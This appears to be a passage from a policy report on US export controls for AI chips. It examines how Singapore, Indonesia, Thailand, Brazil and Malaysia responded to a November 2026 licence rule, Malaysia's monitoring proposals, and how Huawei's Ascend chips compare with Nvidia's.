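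A warning and an entry ban are fairly mild next to the American accusations. Singapore may have been too lenient, the evidence may have been weak, or much of what Megaspeed did may have been legal in Singapore. The home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Super Micro, an American server supplier with an office in Singapore. The ministry has an interest in spreading the blame, but Singaporean investigators would have needed some of that help, because a false declaration about a server's destination often leaves records with the American supplier.

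Wong also had less reason to worry because few of the chips sold through Singapore are used there. In 2025, Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue from chip sales to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Most of the rest never entered the country, because the companies that ordered them through Singapore had them shipped directly elsewhere. Wong expected Singapore to lose some of this trade and thought it could manage the loss. He was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use.

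Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, and by 17 November the two governments had agreed to work on "practical arrangements" for continued access to US AI chips. Teo said she was encouraged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept expanding in Singapore. These three are American companies or parts of American companies, so they could bring in chips without a licence, but local companies need the arrangements.

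By 18 November the two governments had not explained what the arrangements would involve. The arrangements could resemble the UAE's approved-entity list, with Singapore vouching for particular companies, or be little more than a faster queue for licences. In public, Singapore's ministers asked for access for legitimate companies and did not demand that Washington take the country off the list. Singapore reacted more mildly than Poland did to the 2025 quotas, even though BIS is enforcing the requirement Singapore now faces.

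Of the four governments, Singapore has given the clearest evidence of accepting inspection, because it has let American officials in and has offered to do so again. But it has mostly accepted checks on individual suspects. It hasn't yet had to decide whether all its data centres should regularly give Washington lists of their customers, which might be harder for a small country that presents itself as a neutral place to do business.

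### Indonesia tells operators to check their customers

Indonesia took longer to answer, but did so in a similar tone. On 27 November, Meutya Hafid, the minister for communication and digital affairs, said that "Indonesia prioritizes dialogue". She announced that the government would agree a common position among its ministries, strengthen its rules against the misuse of digital infrastructure, and talk to the United States about how to apply for licences.

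Hafid came closest to a security condition when she urged data centres to know who their customers are and what those customers are using the computing power for. Her ministry calls these checks "Know Your Customer" and "Know Your Customer's Workload". The second goes further than checking who owns a company, and an operator would need it to tell a shopping site's recommendation system from the training of a Chinese language model.

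So far, though, this is only advice. Hafid said that operators are expected to carry out the checks effectively, but she did not announce a penalty for those that don't, or require operators to give the results to American officials. BIS could ask for the operators' records as a condition of a licence, but unless operators keep good records, the speech will have changed little.

Hafid also played down the effect on ordinary users, saying that most AI services the public uses, including recommendation systems, fall outside the rule. That is true of the restriction on serving Chinese companies, which has an exception for recommendation systems, but BIS's summary gives no such exception for the five countries' own imports. An Indonesian shopping company that wants to buy AI chips to recommend products would apparently still need a licence.

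Her ministry hadn't heard directly from the companies reported to have stopped their shipments. This suggests that the Indonesian government, like the country's data-centre operators, was learning about the chip supply partly from the news.

Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told reporters at an online briefing on 1 December that Washington looked forward to working with Singapore, Indonesia and others in the region on secure exports of American AI. He also said that only trusted partners would keep their access, but gave no criteria for becoming one. The next day, the Indonesian government was still assessing the rule's impact and preparing to pursue the matter through diplomacy, according to Liputan6's *AS Batasi Ekspor Chip AI, RI Siapkan Jalur Diplomasi* (2026).

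Indonesia has money at stake. Antara reported earlier that the authority in charge of Batam's free-trade zone was overseeing a $5 billion investment in an AI data centre. Batam is a short boat ride from Singapore, but the licence requirement now covers both places, so a local operator can't avoid it by moving from one to the other.

The government has also said it doesn't want to choose sides. Before the rule came out, the senior minister Airlangga Hartarto said that Indonesia had room for both Chinese and American AI initiatives. His remark leaves open buying Chinese chips but doesn't commit Indonesia to buying them. In their statements after 19 November, Indonesian officials emphasised their partnership with the United States and their wish to keep buying from it. They had little reason to threaten to stop while they were still asking how the licences would work.

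### Thailand and Brazil

Thailand is subject to nearly all the same measures as Singapore. It is on the licence list, the Commerce Department's November blacklist included entities there, and Nvidia's halt also applied to Thailand's servers. A Thai company with a clean record therefore faced a new licence requirement and a frozen order in the same fortnight.

Brazil's position is odder because it is the only one of the five countries outside Southeast Asia, it wasn't named in the reports of Nvidia's halt, and none of the entities that the Commerce Department blacklisted with Megaspeed was listed as based there. BIS gave the same general reason for listing all five countries, the risk of diversion, and gave no separate reason for Brazil in the rule's summary.

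The blacklisting is evidence that American officials distrust particular companies in Thailand. It is little evidence about the Thai government, which may not have known what those companies were doing. Brazil's listing is even weaker evidence. American officials made both decisions, so neither shows whether the country accepts or resists American supervision. A Thai or Brazilian agreement to admit inspectors, a formal request for an exemption, or a large purchase from another supplier would be evidence of the country's position.

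### How much lighter the rules are for American companies

Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a "two-tier operating environment", with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and exemptions for American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This is right about imports. A supplier selling a thousand new chips to Microsoft in Singapore has to report the sale, while a supplier selling the same chips to a Singaporean cloud company has to apply to BIS and wait for approval. BIS can attach conditions on security, customers or inspections to that approval.

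Only an American parent exempts a company from the licence requirement, so the requirement covers many companies from friendly countries. A Japanese cloud company, for example, needs a licence to install chips in Singapore but not to install the same chips in Tokyo. BIS seems to trust the company's home country more than the country where it is expanding.

The restriction on Chinese customers applies worldwide, including to American companies. American buyers are excluded only from the five-country requirement. Amazon would have to consider the restriction before renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company in Jakarta, just as an Indonesian competitor would. Both have to check who owns their customers and may have to ask what the customers are running.

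So foreign operators bear most of the burden of getting permission, while everyone has to check customers. BIS still has much more power over the foreign operators because it can delay their next shipment while it examines the last one. For an American buyer in the same city, it only has a report of a completed sale.

There is a reasonable case for treating American operators differently, since they are easier to punish in US courts, as in the UAE. But front companies can fool them too, and a report of where the chips went won't show who has rented them. If the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training models abroad, the operator's nationality is only a rough guide to the risk.

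The exclusion may also change who builds data centres in the region. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, it can cover American end users as well as American recipients of the chips. A local company might therefore be better off constructing the building and letting an American tenant supply the servers. It would avoid applying for licences but be left with the less profitable part of the business. G42 has a similar incentive to find American shareholders before its approval expires in April.

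Local operators could object to the licence rule without objecting to inspections. A Singaporean company might be willing to show BIS its customer list but still resent losing a client to Amazon because Amazon's chips arrived three months earlier.

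## Malaysia: export permits, Chinese customers and a proposed monitoring law

Malaysia began controlling the re-export of American AI chips in July 2025, sixteen months before the United States required licences to send them there. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a national AI project built on Huawei chips, but her office retracted the announcement the next day. Malaysia has therefore shown signs of both accepting US conditions and hedging, though the hedging was brief. Its data centres serve both American and Chinese companies, so the government risks losing one side's business if it favours the other.

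### How much of the boom is Chinese

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of all the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The 86 projects in these sectors were worth RM123.5 billion, about $30 billion, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

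In November 2026, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects were operating, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister of investment, trade and industry, put the combined maximum power demand of all 117 at about 23,500 megawatts. That is almost five times that of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, but the total includes unfinished sites and others that will mostly run ordinary cloud software.

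It is hard to tell how much of this depends on Chinese customers, because the official figures count who invests rather than who rents. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the same nine months, with about RM60 billion. China and Singapore followed with around RM38 billion each. (These totals must cover the whole economy, since together they exceed the data-centre figure.)

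Such figures can easily omit a Chinese customer. Speedmatrix, for example, is a Malaysian company owned by Singapore's Megaspeed. The *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the southern state where the industry has grown fastest. The building belonged to YTL, a Malaysian group. The chips, the building and the company renting the space could all look Malaysian or Singaporean, even though the computing power went to a Chinese company.

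The closest thing to an estimate comes from an anonymous source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project. Speaking about future contracts across Southeast Asia, he told Mustaffa that operators may have signed up for large amounts of electricity with half the capacity reserved for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the signed capacity "may not happen" under the new American rules. He also said operators book power early to lock in the price, since the possible profit can exceed the penalty for not using it. Some of that capacity might never have been built even without the rules.

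Other people in the industry expect less damage. They point out that Malaysian data centres also host cloud services for social media and online shopping, some of which may fall under the American exception for recommendation systems. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) describes doubts about financing and returns that predate the rule, so a project cancelled in 2027 won't necessarily have been cancelled because of export controls.

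### The Huawei project that lasted a day

On 19 May 2025, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said in a speech that Malaysia would be the first country to run servers with Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a national scale. Bloomberg, which had seen her prepared remarks, reported that Malaysia planned to deploy 3,000 of them by 2026. DeepSeek would supply a model.

The speech came at a bad time, only days after BIS had published its warning about using Ascend chips. David Sacks cited it as proof that China was now exporting a complete AI system.

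Teo's office told Bloomberg the next day that it was retracting her remarks on Huawei, without explaining why. Malaysia's trade ministry then said the project was a private venture by a local company, Skyvast, and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any.

The government was probably involved in the project, since a deputy minister had presented it as a national achievement. But a speech followed by a retraction is poor evidence of hedging when the supposed supplier says there was no sale. Even the full 3,000 chips would have been a small backup for an industry of Malaysia's size. The episode is better evidence that Malaysia would quickly drop a Chinese project once the US government noticed it. A private company could still install Chinese chips without a government announcement.

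### The July 2025 permit rule

Malaysia took its first formal step on 14 July 2025, after what Reuters describes as pressure from Washington to stem the flow of chips to China. *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a statement from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US AI chips required a Strategic Trade Permit, effective immediately. Transshipment means moving goods from one ship or aircraft to another on the way to a third country.

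The ministry relied on Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods not on Malaysia's list of controlled items. A person who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that such goods will be misused, or used for a "restricted activity", must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them. The ministry called this a way to close gaps while it considered adding AI chips to the list.

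The rule may be much narrower than the announcement. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, notes that the act defines a restricted activity as supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealing with people who do such work. On a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to these weapons doesn't have to give notice.

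Suppose a dealer in Johor wants to send 500 H100s to an online retailer in Shanghai. The ministry's statement implies that the dealer needs a permit. The law firm's reading would let the dealer ship them without telling anyone, as long as nothing about the buyer suggests weapons work. The firm said it was not yet clear whether the ministry would require notice in every case.

An exporter that must notify sends an assessment form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat, the office that runs the system. If the secretariat decides that the shipment needs a permit, the exporter has to apply for one. A company that deliberately breaks the notice requirement faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $5 million), and an individual faces up to ten years in prison. The fine is small compared with the billions of dollars that Megaspeed spent on Nvidia chips, but the prison term might do more to deter its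 directors.

The rule is broader than its title in one respect. According to the firm, the directive behind it applies regardless of where a chip was made, so it could in principle cover a sufficiently powerful Chinese chip passing through a Malaysian port.

There was still no such requirement for importing chips to use in Malaysia. Oh Ei Sun of the Pacific Research Center of Malaysia told the state news agency Bernama that local data centres would therefore not be affected. But the government also gained no new count of incoming chips, and a Chinese company could rent them in Johor without the chips leaving the country.

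The ministry was fairly open that it wanted to protect Malaysian companies from US sanctions. It told them to respect the international obligations that applied to them "to avoid any secondary sanctions on their businesses". It also said that Malaysia supported trade in line with multilateral commitments, which resembles India's preference for multilateral controls. It never said that it shared the American aim of limiting Chinese AI.

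### A stronger promise that never took effect

Malaysia promised far more in October 2025. The Governments of the United States and Malaysia's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed in Kuala Lumpur, is mostly about tariffs and market access. Article 5.2 deals with export controls. Malaysia would:

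- "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", through its own regulatory process
- ensure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" those controls, where backfilling means supplying what American sellers no longer may
- cooperate, within its own laws, towards restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List
- explore a system for reviewing foreign investment for security risks

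Malaysia named American unilateral controls as the ones it would match, whereas India agreed only to cooperate on export controls in general. Under the text, Washington still has no right to inspect a Malaysian data centre or see its customer list, and Malaysia has no guarantee of chips. If the United States decides that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may" take this into account when it applies its export controls.

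The Malaysian government then played down what it had signed. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says that Article 5.2 "merely states" that the two countries will cooperate on sensitive goods, and that Malaysia would carry it out under Malaysian law. The point about Malaysian law is right, because the article refers to domestic procedures. But "merely" seems to understate a promise to align with every unilateral US control.

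Malaysia wanted lower tariffs in return. The ministry warned that without the agreement, Malaysia's exports would face a tariff of 24% or more instead of 19%, with no exemptions. This was a serious threat because the United States was Malaysia's largest export market. Malaysia therefore made its promise on export controls partly to protect its sales of other goods there.

Four months later, the threat largely disappeared when the US Supreme Court ruled, on 20 February 2026, that the emergency law behind Trump's tariffs didn't authorise them. MITI's *Malaysia Safeguards National Interests Following U.S. Court Decision* (2026) stated that Malaysia had signed the agreement but not ratified it. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* adds that the deal had met a substantial backlash in Malaysia, and that even the trade minister who negotiated it admitted before leaving office that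 it was lopsided.

The agreement's status then became unclear. In March, Johari, the new minister, said it was "not on hold" but "null and void", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026). A day later, Free Malaysia Today's *No US notice on trade deal despite court ruling, says Johari* (2026) reported that the government had received no official notice of a cancellation. By July, he was promising to consult members of parliament before deciding on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). His promise suggests the government still considered ratification possible.

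The agreement was to take effect 60 days after both governments confirmed that they had completed their legal procedures, unless they chose another date. Malaysia had not ratified it, so Article 5.2 was not binding when BIS put Malaysia on its licence list in November. Malaysia had therefore not broken a binding commitment by failing to align with American controls, but it had avoided making the commitment binding for more than a year.

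In late November, Johari said tariff talks with the US would continue into the first quarter of 2027 and that Malaysia wanted the overall tariff on its goods to be no higher than 19%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). He therefore had good reason to avoid a public quarrel with the US government over chips.

### Speedmatrix and the missing law

There is little public evidence that Malaysia has caught anyone under the 2025 permit rule. On 18 November 2026, sixteen months after the rule began, Johari said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that tenants of its data centres had traded or re-exported chips in violation of American rules. He wanted names and shipping manifests before acting, saying, "We cannot simply accuse."

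This standard is fair for punishing a company but weak for detecting smuggling. A government that doesn't know how many chips came in can't easily notice that some have left. Waiting for others to provide evidence also leaves most of the investigating to the Americans.

Malaysian police had been looking into alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, according to an earlier Malaysiakini report linked in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). Officials had also visited data centres that Speedmatrix occupied, but the trade ministry described these visits as routine monitoring.

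On 12 November, Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes him as saying "I cannot see what law that we need to use" if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres. Six days later, Reuters reported that Malaysia was investigating the company. The police inquiry and the minister's remark may have concerned different offences, but the government appeared to be making up its position as the scandal grew.

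His legal point was reasonable, however, because the permit rule covers chips that leave the country, and Speedmatrix was accused of giving Chinese users access to chips that could have stayed in Johor. The United States did not restrict most such rentals until that month. Megaspeed denies breaking American rules and says it welcomes "appropriate government scrutiny".

### The proposed law to count chips

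Johari said at the same event on 12 November that Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor how data centres operate and use advanced chips. Companies applying to build a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they planned to bring in. He said the aim was to ensure that chips under American restrictions entered Malaysia for domestic use and not for re-export.

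The announcement came four days after the reports about Jensen Huang and four days before BIS released its licence rule, so the pressure had begun before Malaysia acted. Johari may have hoped to persuade Washington that a tougher American measure was unnecessary, but it was probably too late for that.

Under the proposed law, operators would report their AI chip imports and power use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Officials would use the power figures to check the declared imports. At the Middle East Institute's figure of about 2 kilowatts per modern chip, a data centre that declared 10,000 chips should draw around 20 megawatts when they are all busy. If it never drew more than 12 megawatts, enough for about 6,000 chips, officials might ask what had happened to the other 4,000.

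An operator could have innocent reasons for low power use. Its chips might be waiting for customers, or doing work that uses less power than the manufacturer's rating. A smuggler could also replace the missing chips with older, cheaper ones and keep those running. Tom's Hardware criticises the plan because power use can vary in this way and because there are no physical audits. Power readings would help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but would not replace the visits.

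The government also has its own reason to want the law, which is to manage electricity use. It plans to charge operators for power capacity they reserve but don't use, the practice the Shanghai source described. Malaysia would have good cause to collect much of this information even without US export controls.

The proposed law would tell the Malaysian government more than it knows now, but that is different from letting American officials inspect.

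| | Malaysia's 2025 permit rule | Malaysia's proposed law | A US licence since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Advanced chips leaving or passing through Malaysia | Data centres and the chips they bring in | AI chips going to non-American buyers in Malaysia |
| What officials could learn | Suspicious shipments, if the exporter gives notice | Operator, location, number of GPUs and power use | Whatever BIS makes a condition, which can include customers |
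| Who receives it | The Strategic Trade Secretariat | The Malaysian government | BIS |

Under Johari's proposal, as Reuters described it, companies would disclose information to the Malaysian government, with no arrangement for passing it to Washington. The two governments could agree on one later, or Malaysia could answer American questions case by case, as Singapore has offered to do. BIS could also ask a licence applicant for a copy of what it told Malaysian officials and compare that with Nvidia's sales records.

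A national law has some advantages over American inspection. Malaysian officials can enter buildings and take companies to local courts, which BIS can't. The law could also cover chips that arrived before November 2026 without an American licence. That would depend on its wording, because Johari spoke mainly about applicants planning new sites, and 55 data centres were already running.

The more important gap is that the disclosures Johari listed don't include who rents the chips. Speedmatrix could have reported its name, its address in Johor and the right number of GPUs, and its electricity use would have matched, but officials would still not have learned about Alibaba. As described in November, the law would help against smuggling but do very little about remote access, which accounts for most of Malaysia's business with Chinese customers.

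### How Malaysia answered the American rule

On 18 November, two days after BIS released the rule, Johari said data-centre operators should comply with it. He called the chips strategic assets and said the rule would give investors "clear direction". He also expected American authorities to carry out more checks on companies with customers from outside the United States, and did not object to that in the remarks Reuters reported.

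Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports, however, that his ministry had asked the US Embassy and American trade officials about licensing and about services that data centres provide to third parties, including rentals to Chinese companies. Malaysia would notify all 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements.

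That last condition could be ordinary caution, since a ministry that misstated a complicated foreign rule to 117 companies would cause problems. It could also be a way to delay, since BIS had already published the rule and operators could have their lawyers read it.

The next day, Deputy Minister Sim Tze Tzin told parliament that Malaysia would review whether chips brought into or through the country had been re-exported and whether those shipments had complied with local law. Customs and other enforcement agencies would help. Alhadjri and Zain describe this as Malaysia's own review under domestic law, so American officials would have to rely on what the Malaysians chose to tell them. Because the review concerns shipments, it could also clear a company that never moved its servers but rented them all to customers in China.

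The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that Malaysian industry leaders and economists responded by asking for better guidance on US licensing and for support from their government to cushion the impact.

The government acted faster when the United States named specific companies. On 24 November, after the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, the trade ministry said that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), which normally works to attract investment, would advise every data-centre operator not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services. The ministry also pointed out that one of the three companies on the US list under Malaysia was Indonesian.

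This is close to what Malaysia had promised on the Entity List in the trade agreement, even though the agreement was not in force. But MIDA gave advice, not an order, and operators already had a reason not to keep the seven companies as tenants, because doing so would have risked their own supply of American chips.

By 3 December, one operator, DayOne Data Centers, was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). It had also put its plans for a stock-market listing on hold. Giving up a paying tenant is better evidence of compliance than a minister's statement, but DayOne hoped to sell shares and had its own reasons to distance itself from Megaspeed.

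Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors were still putting money into the market but had become "more selective", and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. If he is right, banks may do more than the Malaysian government to push operators away from Chinese tenants.

Anwar gave the least compliant answer. On 1 December, he accepted the American rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia had concerns about the restrictions but also had to consider the American companies investing in its semiconductor industry.

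Taken literally, his statement nearly reverses the rule, which exempts American-owned buyers from licensing and restricts other buyers most. He more likely meant that Washington may regulate its own companies but may not decide who else invests in Malaysia. That would be compatible with Johari's instruction, because an operator can obey American law to get American chips even if Malaysia declines to adopt that law. Singapore has taken a similar position, but its prime minister also offered to help American inspectors.

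Anwar can't make Nvidia ship to a Chinese-owned data centre in Johor, but he can let the Chinese company stay and use whatever chips it already has or can get elsewhere. That makes his remark relevant to hedging, although it is a much smaller step than ordering Chinese chips.

### Keeping American chips and Chinese tenants

There is a good case that Malaysia is protecting its access to American technology. It restricted re-exports when the United States did not yet require licences for most Malaysian buyers, and it backed away from Huawei within a day. It has also told operators to follow a foreign rule, even though some will lose business as a result. Malaysia has reason to do this because the United States is its largest foreign investor and largest export market. American cloud companies, which can keep bringing chips into Malaysia without a licence, could also take some of the capacity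 that Chinese tenants leave empty.

The details favour the view that Malaysia is doing the minimum to protect its Chinese business. The permit rule may apply only to shipments with a suspected link to weapons, and the proposed law doesn't cover customers. The government has investigated or shut out companies mainly after Washington or the press had identified them. It signed a much broader commitment in the trade agreement, but told the Malaysian public that the commitment was modest, and then never ratified the agreement. None of these measures requires a data centre to turn away a large Chinese tenant that isn't on a US blacklist.

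The Malaysian government can sincerely oppose chip smuggling and still want Chinese companies to rent computing in Johor. Keeping chips in Malaysia helps its data centres, which earn nothing from chips smuggled to China. The government accepts American controls most readily where they cost Malaysia little, and on rented computing it has so far mostly asked for clarification.

That will be harder to keep up as the American deadline approaches. Malaysian operators already above the limit for Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and they would probably have to identify those customers to apply.

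## What else buyers can get: Chinese chips and other alternatives

A threat to buy elsewhere helps a country bargain only if American officials believe another seller could deliver. The most likely seller is Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's leading alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei offered them abroad in 2025 and 2026, and at the end of November 2026 it began renting its newest ones to foreign customers. As of early December, there was still no publicly confirmed delivery of Ascend chips to a buyer outside China.

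### Huawei's output and the demand at home

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. In computing power, Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

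Epoch AI estimated this from Huawei's likely memory supplies, so it could be some way off. But the *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million.

Memory is the main constraint on China's production of AI chips. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data very quickly, and Chinese companies are only starting to make it in quantity. Huawei has made up the shortfall with smuggled HBM, slower kinds of memory, and a stockpile that Chinese firms built before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

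SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) had already identified HBM as the bottleneck and predicted that Chinese factories would soon make enough processors. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Epoch AI now expects about 430,000 910Cs. The rest of the 1.5 million are newer chips: 750,000 of the 950PR, which has slower memory, and 320,000 of the better 950DT.

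Chinese customers want more of these chips than Huawei can make. According to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a September Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming tight component supplies. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek was planning to install at least 160,000 of them at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about twice that number in 2026.

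Huawei would find it hard to fill the Gulf's orders. On paper, one Nvidia B300 does the work of 6.75 Ascend 950s. If a GB300 performs the same as a B300, replacing the 70,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 and Humain in November 2025 would take about 470,000 Ascend 950s, nearly a third of Huawei's output for 2026. Replacing the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had hoped for would take 675,000 a year.

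Huawei can't replace Nvidia in Abu Dhabi, but it could equip a modest national project if Beijing wanted it to. In August 2026 it offered Egypt 2,008 chips, about 0.1% of the year's production. Bloomberg describes a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad.

### How the chips compare

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 4-bit numbers, operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
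| Speed at which memory feeds the processor | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |
| Peak operations per second for each dollar | 0.10 trillion | 0.34 trillion |
| Most chips in one tightly linked system | 8,192 (planned for late 2026) | 72 |

According to Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls, of 8,000 (2,000 teraflops × 4 bits). That is about half the TPP of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028, but Nvidia is improving faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about 7 times the performance of Huawei's best to 17.5 times in 2027.

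Huawei does better on memory speed, where the two chips may be about equal per dollar. Memory speed matters for running a finished model because the processor often has to wait for data from memory while generating text. Ascend chips could be adequate for a ministry that wants a chatbot for its civil servants, but a company like G42 that wants to train leading models would find them much harder to use.

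Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 linked systems, or supernodes, of 910C chips. In the planned 8,192-chip version, distant chips would have to share slower connections. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this would affect performance, so the number of chips is a poor guide to how well the system will train a model.

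Large systems also need more switches and optical equipment, which take up space, use electricity and break down. Nvidia claims its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. Energy is cheap in the Gulf, so buyers there might tolerate an inefficient system. Inefficiency would be a bigger problem in Malaysia, where the government wants tighter control over the power that data centres reserve.

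Software may put buyers off Huawei's chips more than speed does. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but even with help from Huawei's engineers, it couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

Running models on Huawei's Ascend chips is getting easier. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek open-sourced DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its own models on these chips, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend* (Chu, 2026). The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and the claim that DeepInfer works to the highest standard comes from DeepSeek. But outside engineers can now test the software, and a foreign buyer would have less to build from scratch.

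### Offers, plans and one cluster that is running

Huawei has made many more offers than sales. The table gives the position at the latest report on each.

| Market and date | What Huawei offered or planned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2025 | A couple of thousand of its second-best chips | No completed deal |
| Malaysia, May 2025 | 3,000 chips in a private project | Announcement retracted; Huawei denied any sale |
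| Latin America, June 2026 | Ascend chips in Huawei's own cloud service | Under study, with no timeline |
| South Korea, July 2026 | A first launch in the last quarter of 2026 | A reported plan |
| Egypt, August 2026 | 2,008 chips for government data centres | Egypt announced a centre using Nvidia technology |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | Chips for a national AI project | No decision on a supplier |
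| Foreign cloud customers, November 2026 | Rented computing on Ascend 950 chips | On sale, with one cluster running in China |

Bloomberg reported that Huawei approached buyers in countries including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand in 2025. Those approaches failed partly because Huawei had little to sell. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei couldn't make enough of the 910C, so it offered an older model instead. A buyer that could get Nvidia chips, even with inspections attached, had little reason to accept the older model.

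Huawei's bid in Egypt was more serious. It offered 1,408 of its newest chips for training and 600 new or older chips for running models, and promised to finish in 12 months. Stan estimates that the whole order is equal to a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. The US State Department still tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September.

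Soon after Xi left, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre built on Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). This was an American win, but so far only an announced one. Two weeks later, Egypt was still preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*). The announced sum also can't cover 200 megawatts of Nvidia's best chips. At $40,000 each, $1 billion would buy 25,000 B300s, which would fill about 50 megawatts.

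Egypt has been on the American licence list since 2023, so it will need US permission for the chips. Huawei's bid seems to have given Egypt some bargaining power by prompting a faster and better organised American offer, but it isn't public whether the bid also got Egypt easier security terms.

Malaysia has come closer to choosing Huawei than its one-day announcement in 2025 suggested. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), the government was "seriously evaluating" Huawei hardware in September 2026 as the core of a RM2 billion ($494 million) project to keep national data under Malaysian control. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, identifies the chip as the 910C and says the quantity was unclear.

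Сизов (2026), citing Bloomberg in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, reports that if Malaysia went ahead, it would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. One person familiar with the government's discussions said it would treat the decision as purely commercial. That may be true, but the project is meant to give Malaysia control over its own data, which would also give it a reason to want a supplier that Washington can't cut off. This is better evidence of interest in hedging than the 2025 speech, though it is still not an order.

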